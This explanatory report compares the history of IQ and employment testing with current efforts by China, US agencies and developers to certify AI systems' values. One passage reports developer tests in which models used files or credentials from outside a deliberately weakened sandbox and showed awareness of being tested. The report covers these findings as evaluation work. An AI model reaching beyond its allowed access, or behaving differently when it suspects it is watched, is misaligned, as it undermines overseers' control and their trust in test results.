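# What the history of psychological testing warns about certifying the values of AI systems

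## What is a gatekeeping test, and what would it mean to certify an AI's values?

Psychological testers give people a standard set of questions or tasks and infer from their responses a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, honesty or emotional stability. Over the twentieth century, schools came to use these tests to place pupils, armies to sort recruits, and employers to choose among applicants. American courts use them to help decide which convicted murderers the state may execute. Governments and companies now test AI systems in a similar way. They measure how honest a system is, which way its answers lean politically or how readily it helps with a crime, and the results affect whether it may go on sale. China has rules of this kind for chatbots open to the public, and the United States has them for language models that federal agencies buy.

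A gatekeeping test is one whose result decides whether a person is admitted to a school or hired for a job, or whether a machine can enter the market or qualify for a government contract.

### What a test measures

The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) describes testing as the use of standardized procedures, under particular conditions, to obtain "a representative sample of behavior". Every examiner reads the same instructions and scores the answers by the same rules, because a hint from an examiner would raise the score without raising the ability. The forty words in a vocabulary test, for example, are a sample from which the examiner estimates how many of the tens of thousands of other words the person knows, and often draws a conclusion about intelligence.

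Testers call the unseen quality a construct. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. Intelligence and political neutrality are both constructs. People introduce constructs to explain why certain behaviours tend to go together, and a construct is worth keeping if it helps to predict behaviour that the test did not include.

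Ability tests are meant to measure how well a person can perform, while tests of personality, attitudes and values are meant to measure how the person usually behaves. The Institute of Medicine notes that questions on the second kind of test rarely have correct answers, although an employer may well have preferred ones. This matters for gatekeeping because applicants can't get better at mathematics just by deciding to, but they can choose the answers a conscientious person would give. Tests of an AI system's values are also meant to measure usual behaviour.

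A teacher who has a pupil's reading score can weigh it against months of classwork. An institution uses the score differently when it sets a cut score, which separates passing from failing, and ties a consequence to it. This reduces a scale with dozens of steps to two groups, so people with nearly the same score may be treated very differently. The institution can mistakenly pass someone who lacks the quality being tested (a false positive) or fail someone who has it (a false negative). Raising the cut score reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and no cut score on an imperfect test eliminates both. Where to set it depends on which mistake does more harm, which data about the test can't determine.

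### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats or slightly rewords it. Classical test theory treats every score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get over an unlimited number of equivalent versions of the test. The error comes from things like a headache, a noisy room, practice on an earlier version, or a lucky guess. Reliability ranges from 0 to 1. A reliability of 0.91 means that 91 percent of the variation in a group's scores, measured as variance, reflects differences in true scores, and the other 9 percent is error.

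Validity is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret and use a test's scores. Because it depends on the interpretation and use, nobody can establish once and for all that a test is valid. A 1999 U.S. Department of Labor guide for employers gives the example of a test that predicts technical proficiency on the job but may not predict leadership or absenteeism. The guide adds that evidence from managers may not hold for clerks. A test can also be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores, and still be useless for its purpose. For example, a tape measure gives nearly the same height every time, but height is a poor guide to honesty. Reliability is still necessary, because nobody can draw a sound conclusion from scores that vary at random.

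One kind of evidence for a test's validity is the validity coefficient, which is the correlation, from -1 to 1, between test scores and the outcome the test is supposed to predict, such as later performance at work. The U.S. Department of Labor guide gave .21 to .35 as typical for a single employment test, and classed anything above .35 as "very beneficial". Coefficients rarely passed .40, because success in a job depends on many things that a single test doesn't measure.

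These are modest figures. Suppose that half of all applicants would do well in a job, and that an employer hires everyone in the top half of the test scores. With a coefficient of zero, 50 of every 100 people hired would do well. With a coefficient of .30, about 60 would, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve. A firm that hires thousands gains a good deal from those extra ten per hundred. But about 40 of every 100 people hired would still not do well, and about 40 of every 100 turned away would have.

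### One point either side of the line

Unreliability does most damage near the cut score. Testers express it there as the standard error of measurement (SEM), which is the spread of the scores that one person would get by taking the test again and again under identical conditions. The formula follows from the split between true score and error. If reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true scores, then the share that comes from error is 1 minus the reliability. Taking the square root turns that share back into points on the scale:

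SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average. On an IQ scale, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 15. With a reliability of 0.91, the standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.09 = 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 points.

So a test with high reliability still gives a score more than 4.5 points away from a person's true score about one time in three. A score of 71 is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 62 to 80. If the cut score is 70, two people with true scores of 69 and 71 each have about a 41 percent chance of landing on the wrong side of it. When both take the test, the person with the lower true score gets the higher score nearly four times out of ten.

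Leading IQ tests are more precise than this example. Psychologists cited two to the US Supreme Court that had average standard errors of 2.16 and 2.30 points. Even with a standard error of 2.16 points, a person whose true score is 71 will score below 70 about one time in three.

The US Constitution forbids the execution of people with intellectual disability, but Florida's courts rejected the claim of anyone who scored above 70 on an IQ test, without hearing other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, sentenced to death there for murder, had a score of 71, one point above the cutoff. He had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, with results from 60 to 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion read the 71 as a range from 66 to 76 and held that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin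 of error must be allowed to present other evidence.

How to combine several scores remains unsettled. In *Hamm v. Smith*, an Alabama prisoner had five scores between 72 and 78, and the lowest could mean a true score of 69. The Court took the case to decide how judges should weigh such scores together but dismissed it in 2026 without deciding, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) recounts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor observed that none of the parties had offered a single scientific method for doing so. Averaging reduces chance errors, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the test or in how examiners give it, which can produce the same wrong score repeatedly.

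### Large language models as test-takers

Most of the AI systems in question are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a computer works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next word or piece of a word and adjusting the numbers to make the right prediction more likely. Further training then favours answers that people or other models have rated highly. The finished model writes its answers one piece of text at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Many products also connect the model to tools, so that it can run programs, use websites or send messages. Developers may write down the values they want and train the model towards them, but they must then find out whether the training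 worked, largely by watching what the model does.

A model's values here are its dispositions, or lasting tendencies to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it feels or believes anything.

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a model admits its mistakes. The buyer can use a self-report test, such as a direct question or a questionnaire about honesty, to get the model's description of itself. The buyer can also run a behavioural evaluation, such as setting the model an impossible programming task and recording whether it reports the failure or fakes a result. Both differ from behaviour in use, which is what the model does over the following months as customers give it real work, under instructions and pressures the buyer never thought to try. The buyer cares about behaviour in use, but usually has to decide whether to buy before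 there is any to observe.

The three can differ in AI systems, as they can in people. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to give language models personality questionnaires written for humans. With early models, reversing the order of the questions, a change people would hardly notice, could alter the answers substantially, which is a problem of reliability. The paper also cautions that nobody had shown that a construct which organizes human behaviour also organizes a model's. Consistent answers would not remove that doubt. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned the US government that checks before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular contexts.

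It is also less obvious who is taking the test. A model can play many roles on instruction, and its developer can later retrain it. Wang and colleagues ask whether a retrained model is still the "same person", and whether a hundred answers from one model are a hundred measurements of one individual or single measurements of a hundred individuals. They suggest checking how much the answers vary from one setting to another. Low variation would point to an individual and high variation to a population, though they leave open how much variation counts as high.

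### What a certificate covers

ISO's *Conformity assessment*, an explanatory page from the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The formal vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) reserves the term for third parties. A company that vouches for its own product makes a "declaration", and a purchaser who checks the goods is a second party with an interest in them. A certificate carries no legal guarantee by itself, though a law or a contract can attach consequences to it. Certification becomes licensing when a government forbids release without a certificate, as NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a chapter of a US government report on AI accountability, points out.

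Value certification is a formal finding that an AI system has acceptable values or dispositions, where permission or purchase depends on that finding. The term is broader than ISO's because the finding may come from a regulator or a purchasing office as well as an outside laboratory.

Much of what people call AI certification has nothing to do with values. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) lists AI systems, development processes, engineers and whole companies among the things that a body might certify. To certify procedures, an auditor with access to a company's records checks things outsiders cannot see, such as whether the company documented its training data and tested its product before release. A company with excellent procedures may still sell a system that misbehaves. Certifying performance means checking how well a system does a defined task, such as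 spotting tumours in scans, where the examiner can compare its answers with the right ones. Certifying values means vouching, for example, that a system will not deceive its users or favour one political party, including in situations that no examiner has tried. Cihon and colleagues put bias among the qualities that outsiders can detect only as a trend over many observations. A certifier of values has to establish the trend and then infer a disposition that will persist.

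*AI Certification* describes two ways a certificate can fail. It can be false because the system does not meet the criteria. Or the system can meet every criterion while the criteria fail to serve their purpose, as when a chatbot passes a neutrality checklist but slants its answers on subjects the checklist leaves out. The second failure is close to what psychological testers would call a lack of validity. Retraining can also change a system's behaviour after the assessment, so *AI Certification* recommends continuous assessment by qualified assessors who collect their own evidence. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) also calls for continuous monitoring and re-evaluation, and reports that the international standards bodies had not yet fully established a certification process for AI.

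An employer who gives applicants an honesty questionnaire and a government office that tests a chatbot for neutrality are doing the same kind of thing. Each collects a small sample of behaviour under test conditions, infers a hidden disposition that should also appear elsewhere, and admits or excludes based on that inference. Employers, schools, armies and courts have made such inferences about people for more than a century, leaving a long record of how they turned out, while the record for AI systems covers only a few years.

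## Which rules already admit or exclude AI systems by their values?

China's rule comes closest to certifying values. Companies must file a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public, and a national standard sets the share of test questions that a model must answer acceptably. The US government requires the language models it buys to be truthful and politically neutral, but it sets no pass mark. Developers also assess how their models behave before releasing them, partly by choice and partly because the European Union asks them to.

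### China's list of 31 risks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, 2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, which produce text, images, audio or video for the public. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so its force comes mainly from China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in effect since 2023. These require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. The standard mainly concerns these services, and its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports. A provider could in principle depart from the standard, but would then have to satisfy officials in some other way.

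An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The group at the head of the list, content that violates "socialist core values", includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, and harm to the "national image". It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, so one heading covers both political loyalty and material that many other governments restrict. The provider prepares a bank of test questions that covers every risk, with these minimums:

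| Group of risks | Risks | Questions on each | Questions in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |
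| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The bank must have at least 2,000 questions in total, and the provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes. Preparation also includes writing rules for deciding whether an answer contains a risk and updating the bank at least monthly.

Under section B.2.2.2 of the standard, an examiner draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank and puts them to the model, and people judge the answers. In another check on at least 1,000 questions, software judges the answers by searching for keywords or using a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. At least 90 percent of the answers in each check must be acceptable.

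Section B.2.2.2 sets a pass mark for the total score but no minimum for any single risk, so a model could pass while giving a prohibited answer to every question on separatism. If a bank of 2,000 questions included 50 on separatism, and the model answered all the others acceptably, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of the 50, and the model's expected score would be 97.5 percent. Even if the draw included all 50, the model would score 95 percent and pass.

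A model could fail every question on three such risks and still average 92.5 percent. If it failed every question on four, it would average exactly 90 percent and pass about half the time, depending on which questions were drawn. If it failed every question on all eight risks under socialist core values, it would miss 400 of 2,000 questions and clearly fail, with an average of 80 percent. But 2,000 is only the minimum, and if the provider wrote 5,000 questions with 50 for each of the eight risks, the same model would average 92 percent. Officials reviewing the filing might well object to such a bank, though the written minimums permit it.

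A model that refused every question would produce no prohibited content and would score 100 percent. The standard therefore adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model must refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks under socialist core values and discrimination. The other contains questions it must not refuse, on subjects a cautious developer might avoid, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The examiner draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

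These tests catch some failures that the 90 percent rule would miss, since a model that readily answers extreme questions will have a low refusal rate. But like that rule, they score totals across all risks. In a bank of 500 questions, a model that wrongly answered all 20 on one risk and refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96 percent. With a draw of 300 questions, it would pass about 19 times in 20.

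A provider must pass every part of the output test to comply, so a high score for acceptable content can't make up for too many refusals. Within the content score, though, good answers about copyright can make up for bad answers about terrorism. This may be reasonable for a regulator that wants to limit the total amount of prohibited material, but it is a poor way to show that a model lacks a particular harmful disposition.

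Much of the standard concerns the provider's procedures. A provider may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". The people who label training data must themselves pass an assessment. After an important update to a model, the provider must organize a new in-house safety assessment. During training, the provider may use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, which risks training the model for the test.

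More than half of the organizations that drafted the standard are companies. They include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which offer AI models or services of the kind the standard covers. Universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part. The companies know how to test models, but they have an interest in how hard the test is. According to an editor's note to the English translation, it is unclear whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

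China's system is value certification in the sense used here, because permission to operate depends partly on a finding about what the model will say. A provider can carry out the assessment itself, so the finding may begin as what ISO calls a declaration. Official filing then gives the finding legal consequences.

### Two principles for federal buyers

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order covers language models that the federal government buys and doesn't stop companies from selling other models to the public. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend and buy, told agencies how to apply the order. The instructions are in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Russell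 Vought (2025).

The order has two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

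The neutrality principle places one requirement on the model and another on its developer. A tester can sample the model's answers for a political lean, but can't tell from the answers alone whether anyone intended it, because a model can pick up a lean from its training text without its developer planning it. Evidence of intent has to come from the company, for example from its instructions to the people who rated the model's answers.

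M-26-04 accordingly depends heavily on documents. An agency must ask every vendor for four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which separates permitted from forbidden uses
- a model, system or data card, which often summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask how the developer trained the model, which standing instructions the model receives and which outputs its filters block. It can also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as the memo's example of a test that uses pairs of prompts on political topics. The agency can also ask about any changes made to comply with another government's regulations, which would include changes to satisfy China's standard. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding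 sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

The agency then has to determine whether the model complies with the principles. M-26-04 provides no common test or cut score, so two agencies could read the same documents and disagree. It does allow for differences in use. Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

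The memo tells agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which supports terminating a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The requirements apply to new contracts, and agencies should add them to existing ones where practicable. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies don't have to impose the terms on models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should still check those models before use.

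The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Its expiry would not by itself repeal the executive order.

M-26-04 is mainly a disclosure rule backed by contract terms. It involves some value certification, because the agency has to judge whether the model complies. But the agency can base that judgment on the vendor's documents, without testing the model, and no other agency has to accept the result.

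### A contract clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts through which many federal agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026 it released a draft clause for contracts involving AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Much of the draft concerned who owns government data and who may use it, but it also included the two principles. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compared the draft with the revision GSA published on 17 June.

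The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a system complied with the principles. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It also barred a system from refusing to produce an output on the basis of the contractor's or AI provider's discretionary policies. This would have affected values that developers build in deliberately, such as a refusal to help with certain kinds of surveillance.

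In its June draft, GSA dropped the ban on such refusals and the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, but it made the neutrality requirement stricter. Contractors would have to "ensure" compliance, and making an effort would not be enough. The draft also listed ways someone might introduce bias, including the choice of training data, later fine-tuning and the instructions given to the model.

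The June revision kept the government's right to test models by undisclosed methods. Officials could run automated assessments at any time, unannounced, using their own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions for scoring a model. They had to reveal the benchmarks and methods only if they cited biased AI as the reason for acting against the contractor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the June draft required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause.

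Under the June draft, a contractor would therefore have guaranteed its result on a test it could not see. Many contractors would also have been reselling another company's model, which they had little power to change. The draft set a penalty without specifying what evidence would justify imposing it. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and several other advocacy groups objected that the draft never explained how to implement or measure terms such as "objectivity" and "historical accuracy".

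GSA announced a final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog on procurement law. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that it can use before formal rulemaking, which is still to come. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature. It doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

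The final neutrality terms are much milder than the June terms. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users seek facts or analysis. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. Because the standard is reasonable efforts, a contractor can defend itself by showing what it did, even if the model sometimes fails. This moves the clause from certifying values towards checking procedures.

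The government kept its right to run automated assessments, which can cover "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Will reports no duty to disclose the benchmarks and no express right to keep them secret. The government can also suspend use of a model at any time, even if the model hasn't failed a test. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 percent of the affected order's value.

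Contractors must also tell the government within seven calendar days of a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less truthful. This duty covers later updates, which a test before purchase would miss. But somebody has to measure bias before and after a change to know whether the duty applies.

Lawyers and advocacy groups mostly welcomed the retreat. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who thinks the changes show how unworkable the neutrality requirement was "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Officials could use the phrase to exclude a vendor whose views they dislike. The worry has some basis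 because the final clause still lets the government ask for documents and testing methods tied to the Unbiased AI Principles, although it no longer lists them.

Under the contract clause, the government may examine a model's behaviour and stop using it, but it doesn't have to test every model or issue a formal finding before it buys.

### Developers' own gates, and Europe's code

Before releasing a model, a developer may carry out an alignment assessment, a set of tests meant to show whether the model acts as its developer intends. Anthropic did this for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. It rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, according to the news site Help Net Security.

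In one behavioural evaluation, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and recorded whether the model used files or login credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop from Mythos 5 is large, and it reflects what the model did, which is better evidence than its own description of its values. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

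This kind of assessment is an informal gate, in which Anthropic chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether they are good enough for release. It also publishes the results, a form of disclosure that lets customers and critics examine them. But the rating is Anthropic's declaration about its own product, so a customer who accepts it is trusting the company's judgment as well as its data.

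The European Union has made part of this practice more formal. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by signing the code or in some other way. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Signatories are asked to consider these models' propensities, the code's word for roughly what this report calls dispositions, including misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, lawlessness and resistance to having goals changed.

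The commitment to test propensities is looser than the list may suggest. Signatories promise evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are things like the model's tools and access. The evaluations assess particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Signatories must define levels of risk in terms of capabilities and may add propensities, so a model's capabilities remain the main basis for the decision.

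Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and they commit not to release a model that fails them. They report their reasoning and test results to the EU's AI Office. The code has no common pass mark for propensities, and a developer doesn't need a certificate of its model's values to sell the model in Europe.

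## How did mental tests gain authority before they had been validated?

Mental tests spread much faster than evidence about what they measured. In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a set of short tasks to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed special teaching. By 1930 American psychologists had given tests derived from it to about 1.7 million soldiers, schools were buying similar tests by the million, and colleges had begun to use one to choose students. The US Supreme Court had also let Virginia sterilize a woman whom the state called "feeble-minded", partly because of a test score.

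Psychologists already knew that they could check a mental test by comparing its scores with students' grades. In the 1890s James McKeen Cattell tested Columbia University students on measures such as hand strength, reaction time and the perception of time. If these reflected mental ability, high scorers should have earned better grades. Repeated studies found no consistent relationship, and Cattell's programme failed (Crump, 2021, *Intelligence Testing*).

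### A test for Paris schools

French officials were already sending some children to special schools or institutions. Binet thought how they chose these children was arbitrary and open to bias, since a teacher could get rid of an unruly pupil by calling the child mentally unfit. A standard test could protect such children. When he tested children in institutions, he found some who did as well as ordinary pupils.

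Binet and Simon chose more demanding tasks than Cattell's, such as repeating long sentences, and sorted them by age. A task became a test for seven-year-olds if about 65 percent of the seven-year-olds they examined could do it. The American journalist Walter Lippmann later pointed out in *Debunking Intelligence Experts* (1922) that Binet could have chosen a different percentage, so that 10 percent or 50 percent of children counted as backward.

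Examiners calculated a child's "mental age" from the tasks the child passed. Under Binet's rule of 1911, each task was worth a fifth of a year. A child who passed everything at the six-year level and eight harder tasks had a mental age of 6 + 8/5, or 7.6. Binet warned that the fraction did not deserve "absolute confidence", because it varied appreciably from one examination to the next.

Binet also thought it premature to call mental ability fixed or inherited, and believed that teaching might improve it. He feared that different examiners would classify the same borderline child differently, according to *Lessons From the Past*, a history of school testing by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. But he imagined a future society that would use accurate tests to sort everyone into suitable work.

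### What Goddard and Terman changed

Henry Goddard, who directed research at an institution for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey, helped bring the test to the United States. He used mental age to define grades of deficiency. An "idiot" had the mental age of a two-year-old, and an "imbecile" had that of a three- to seven-year-old. He invented the word "moron" for people with mental ages of eight to twelve.

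Goddard warned that morons looked normal and that perhaps only a test could identify them. This gave institutions a reason to test people who seemed healthy. It also made the diagnosis hard to dispute, because looking and behaving normally no longer counted as evidence against the score.

At Stanford University, Lewis Terman revised the tasks, which had given different results in California than in Paris. His version, the Stanford-Binet of 1916, reported an intelligence quotient:

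IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

A child of five with a mental age of four therefore had an IQ of 80. Terman thought that IQ mostly reflected inherited ability. He wanted schools to find gifted children and educate them well, but he also predicted that tests would bring "tens of thousands of these high-grade defectives" under society's surveillance. He wrote that this would eventually lead to fewer births among the feeble-minded, and less crime and poverty. Terman was a eugenicist, one of many educated Americans who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children.

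Binet offered his score as a rough description of a child's current performance, to help decide how to teach the child. Goddard and Terman treated much the same score as a measurement of a lasting trait, which could justify confining someone or preventing them from having children. That claim needed separate evidence, because a test could succeed in sorting schoolchildren without measuring a lasting trait.

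### Testing 1.7 million soldiers

The United States entered the First World War in 1917 and had to place huge numbers of recruits whom no officer knew. Robert Yerkes, the president of the American Psychological Association, led a committee that included Goddard and Terman. The army's psychologists developed and tried out an intelligence test in less than a month.

An examiner gave the Stanford-Binet to one person at a time. The army needed tests for whole rooms of men, so its psychologists used multiple-choice questions that clerks could mark with stencils. Recruits who could read English took the Alpha test. Those who couldn't took Beta, which relied on pictures, diagrams and numbers. One part of Beta showed drawings with something missing, such as a tennis court without a net. A recruit who had never seen tennis could fail that item however intelligent he was. Understanding Race's *Yerkes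 Intelligence Test* reports that men took the tests under markedly different conditions, and that scores tended to reflect how long a man had lived in the United States and how well he knew its dominant culture.

The psychologists set the time limits so that 5 percent or fewer of an average group could finish. They graded recruits from A to D−, and 4.5 percent received an A. Yerkes listed five purposes for the tests, including finding able men to promote, matching men to army jobs and eliminating the feeble-minded. The army used the scores to help decide who went to officer training and who went to the trenches.

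Psychologists checked the tests by comparing scores with officers' ratings of their men. *Lessons From the Past* gives correlations in the low .60s for Alpha and in the .50s for Beta, which are high for a single employment test. But the ratings were officers' opinions, and there is little evidence that those opinions were sound. Agreement with an officer also could not show that a recruit's ability was inborn. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring recalled competent army surgeons who had scored low, though nobody doubted their value to the army.

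Many soldiers were sceptical too. History Matters' *The March of the Psychos* (1918) reprints a poem from a camp newspaper that made fun of the examiners. The army had mixed feelings about the programme and stopped testing after the war.

### From the army to the classroom

Schools adopted the tests as the army was dropping them. Public school enrolment had risen from 6.8 million in 1870 to 15.5 million in 1900, and in New York nearly half of all pupils in 1922 were older than normal for their grade. Administrators wanted to group pupils by ability, and the tests seemed suitable because the army had used them to sort soldiers. By the mid-1920s, most large cities used intelligence tests to group pupils. Related surveys of large cities found ability grouping in 90 percent of elementary schools and 65 percent of high schools.

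A test score also seemed fairer than a teacher's opinion. Supporters presented the tests as a way to reward merit regardless of family, which appealed to many people who had no interest in eugenics. Some Black scholars, including Horace Mann Bond, rejected claims of inborn racial inferiority without denying that intelligence could be measured, because high scores by Black children could count against those claims. *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy*, by Arnold-Forster, gives this account and also describes how psychologists had worked for decades to be recognized as scientists. The army had now given them a national demonstration of their tests.

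The same people often developed, recommended and sold the tests. Arthur Otis, who had worked on the army's multiple-choice questions, became test editor at the publisher World Book. Terman chaired a National Education Association subcommittee on the use of intelligence tests in elementary schools, which published a favourable report in 1922. World Book had published nearly half a million tests by the autumn of 1920, and by 1930 Terman's intelligence and achievement tests together sold about two million copies a year. Other publishers went directly to the public. *Measure Your Mind* (Trabue and Stockbridge, 1920) was a popular guide to measuring intelligence "by scientific methods", built around the authors' own "Mentimeter" tests.

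Yerkes and a colleague, Clarence Yoakum, had warned that the army test was dangerous "in the hands of the inexpert" because it was easy to give and score, and said they had not prepared it for civilian use. But schools with thousands of pupils wanted a test that was easy to use. Researchers went on studying the tests while schools acted on the results, so evidence of a flaw would now threaten both a business and an established system of classes.

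### Lippmann against Terman

Lippmann attacked the tests in six articles in the *New Republic* in October and November 1922, and the philosopher John Dewey wrote two articles supporting him. Terman (1922) replied in the same magazine that December with *The Great Conspiracy*. He wrote that validity was "hardly a question the psychologist would care to debate with Mr. Lippmann", but he addressed the main points. Lippmann answered him in January 1923.

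Lippmann and Terman first argued about the average American's mental age. The army's psychologists had put the average for white draftees at about 13, and popular writers announced that the average American had the mind of a 14-year-old. Lippmann called this nonsense, because the average adult can't be less intelligent than the average adult. He blamed Terman's standard for adults, which was based on a few hundred Californians, and said the much larger army sample had proved it wrong. Terman answered that psychologists had also given the army tests to large groups of schoolchildren, and that draftees had scored below the average 14-year-old on every test.

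Terman was right that the finding did not depend on the Californians he tested. Arnold-Forster adds that the army tests drew on Terman's own methods, so their results were unlikely to contradict his. But Terman conceded that some psychologists wanted to rename the 14-year tests "Average Adult", and the same scores would not have caused alarm under that name.

Lippmann also argued that the army had made A grades scarce by limiting the time, and could have doubled their number by allowing more. Terman cited an experiment in which 510 men took the tests with both regular and double time. The two sets of scores correlated at .965, so the men's ranking barely changed. But the ranking could have stayed the same even if every man scored higher with double time, and then more of them would have passed a fixed mark for an A. Terman's evidence therefore didn't refute Lippmann, who was right that the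 testers' choices determined how many people counted as superior.

Lippmann observed that tossing coins would produce a bell-shaped distribution like that of IQs. Terman agreed, but denied ever having used the curve as proof and pointed out that children who took a test twice got similar scores. The correlations were nearly always above .80, while coin tosses would give zero. This is good evidence of reliability, but Lippmann had already accepted that scores were fairly stable. He wanted to know whether they reflected an ability to deal with life or only an ability to pass tests.

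The best available evidence for the tests came from schools. In Terman's studies, IQ correlated .45 with the quality of schoolwork and .48 with teachers' ratings of intelligence. Lippmann thought the tests might well sort pupils better than existing examinations, but he denied that success at school proved general intelligence. He also noted that the first children tested were only in their early twenties, too young to show how they would do in life. Terman thought it absurd to wait a lifetime before calling a child who couldn't get past fourth grade less intelligent than one who entered college at 16. That is a fair reply about extreme cases, but schools were also using the scores to separate children who differed by much less.

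They disagreed most about heredity. Terman had found that children from higher social classes had higher IQs, but that the correlation fell from .43 at ages five to eight to .29 at ages twelve to fourteen. He reasoned that if homes shaped intelligence, their effect should grow with time. Lippmann replied that home is an infant's whole world but only part of an older child's, so its influence should shrink. He added that Terman had tested nobody under four, and so couldn't separate inheritance from the first years of upbringing. He also thought the IQ formula encouraged people to mistake IQ for a fixed endowment. The formula compares children with others of the same age, so a child's IQ can stay at 100 through years of rapid learning.

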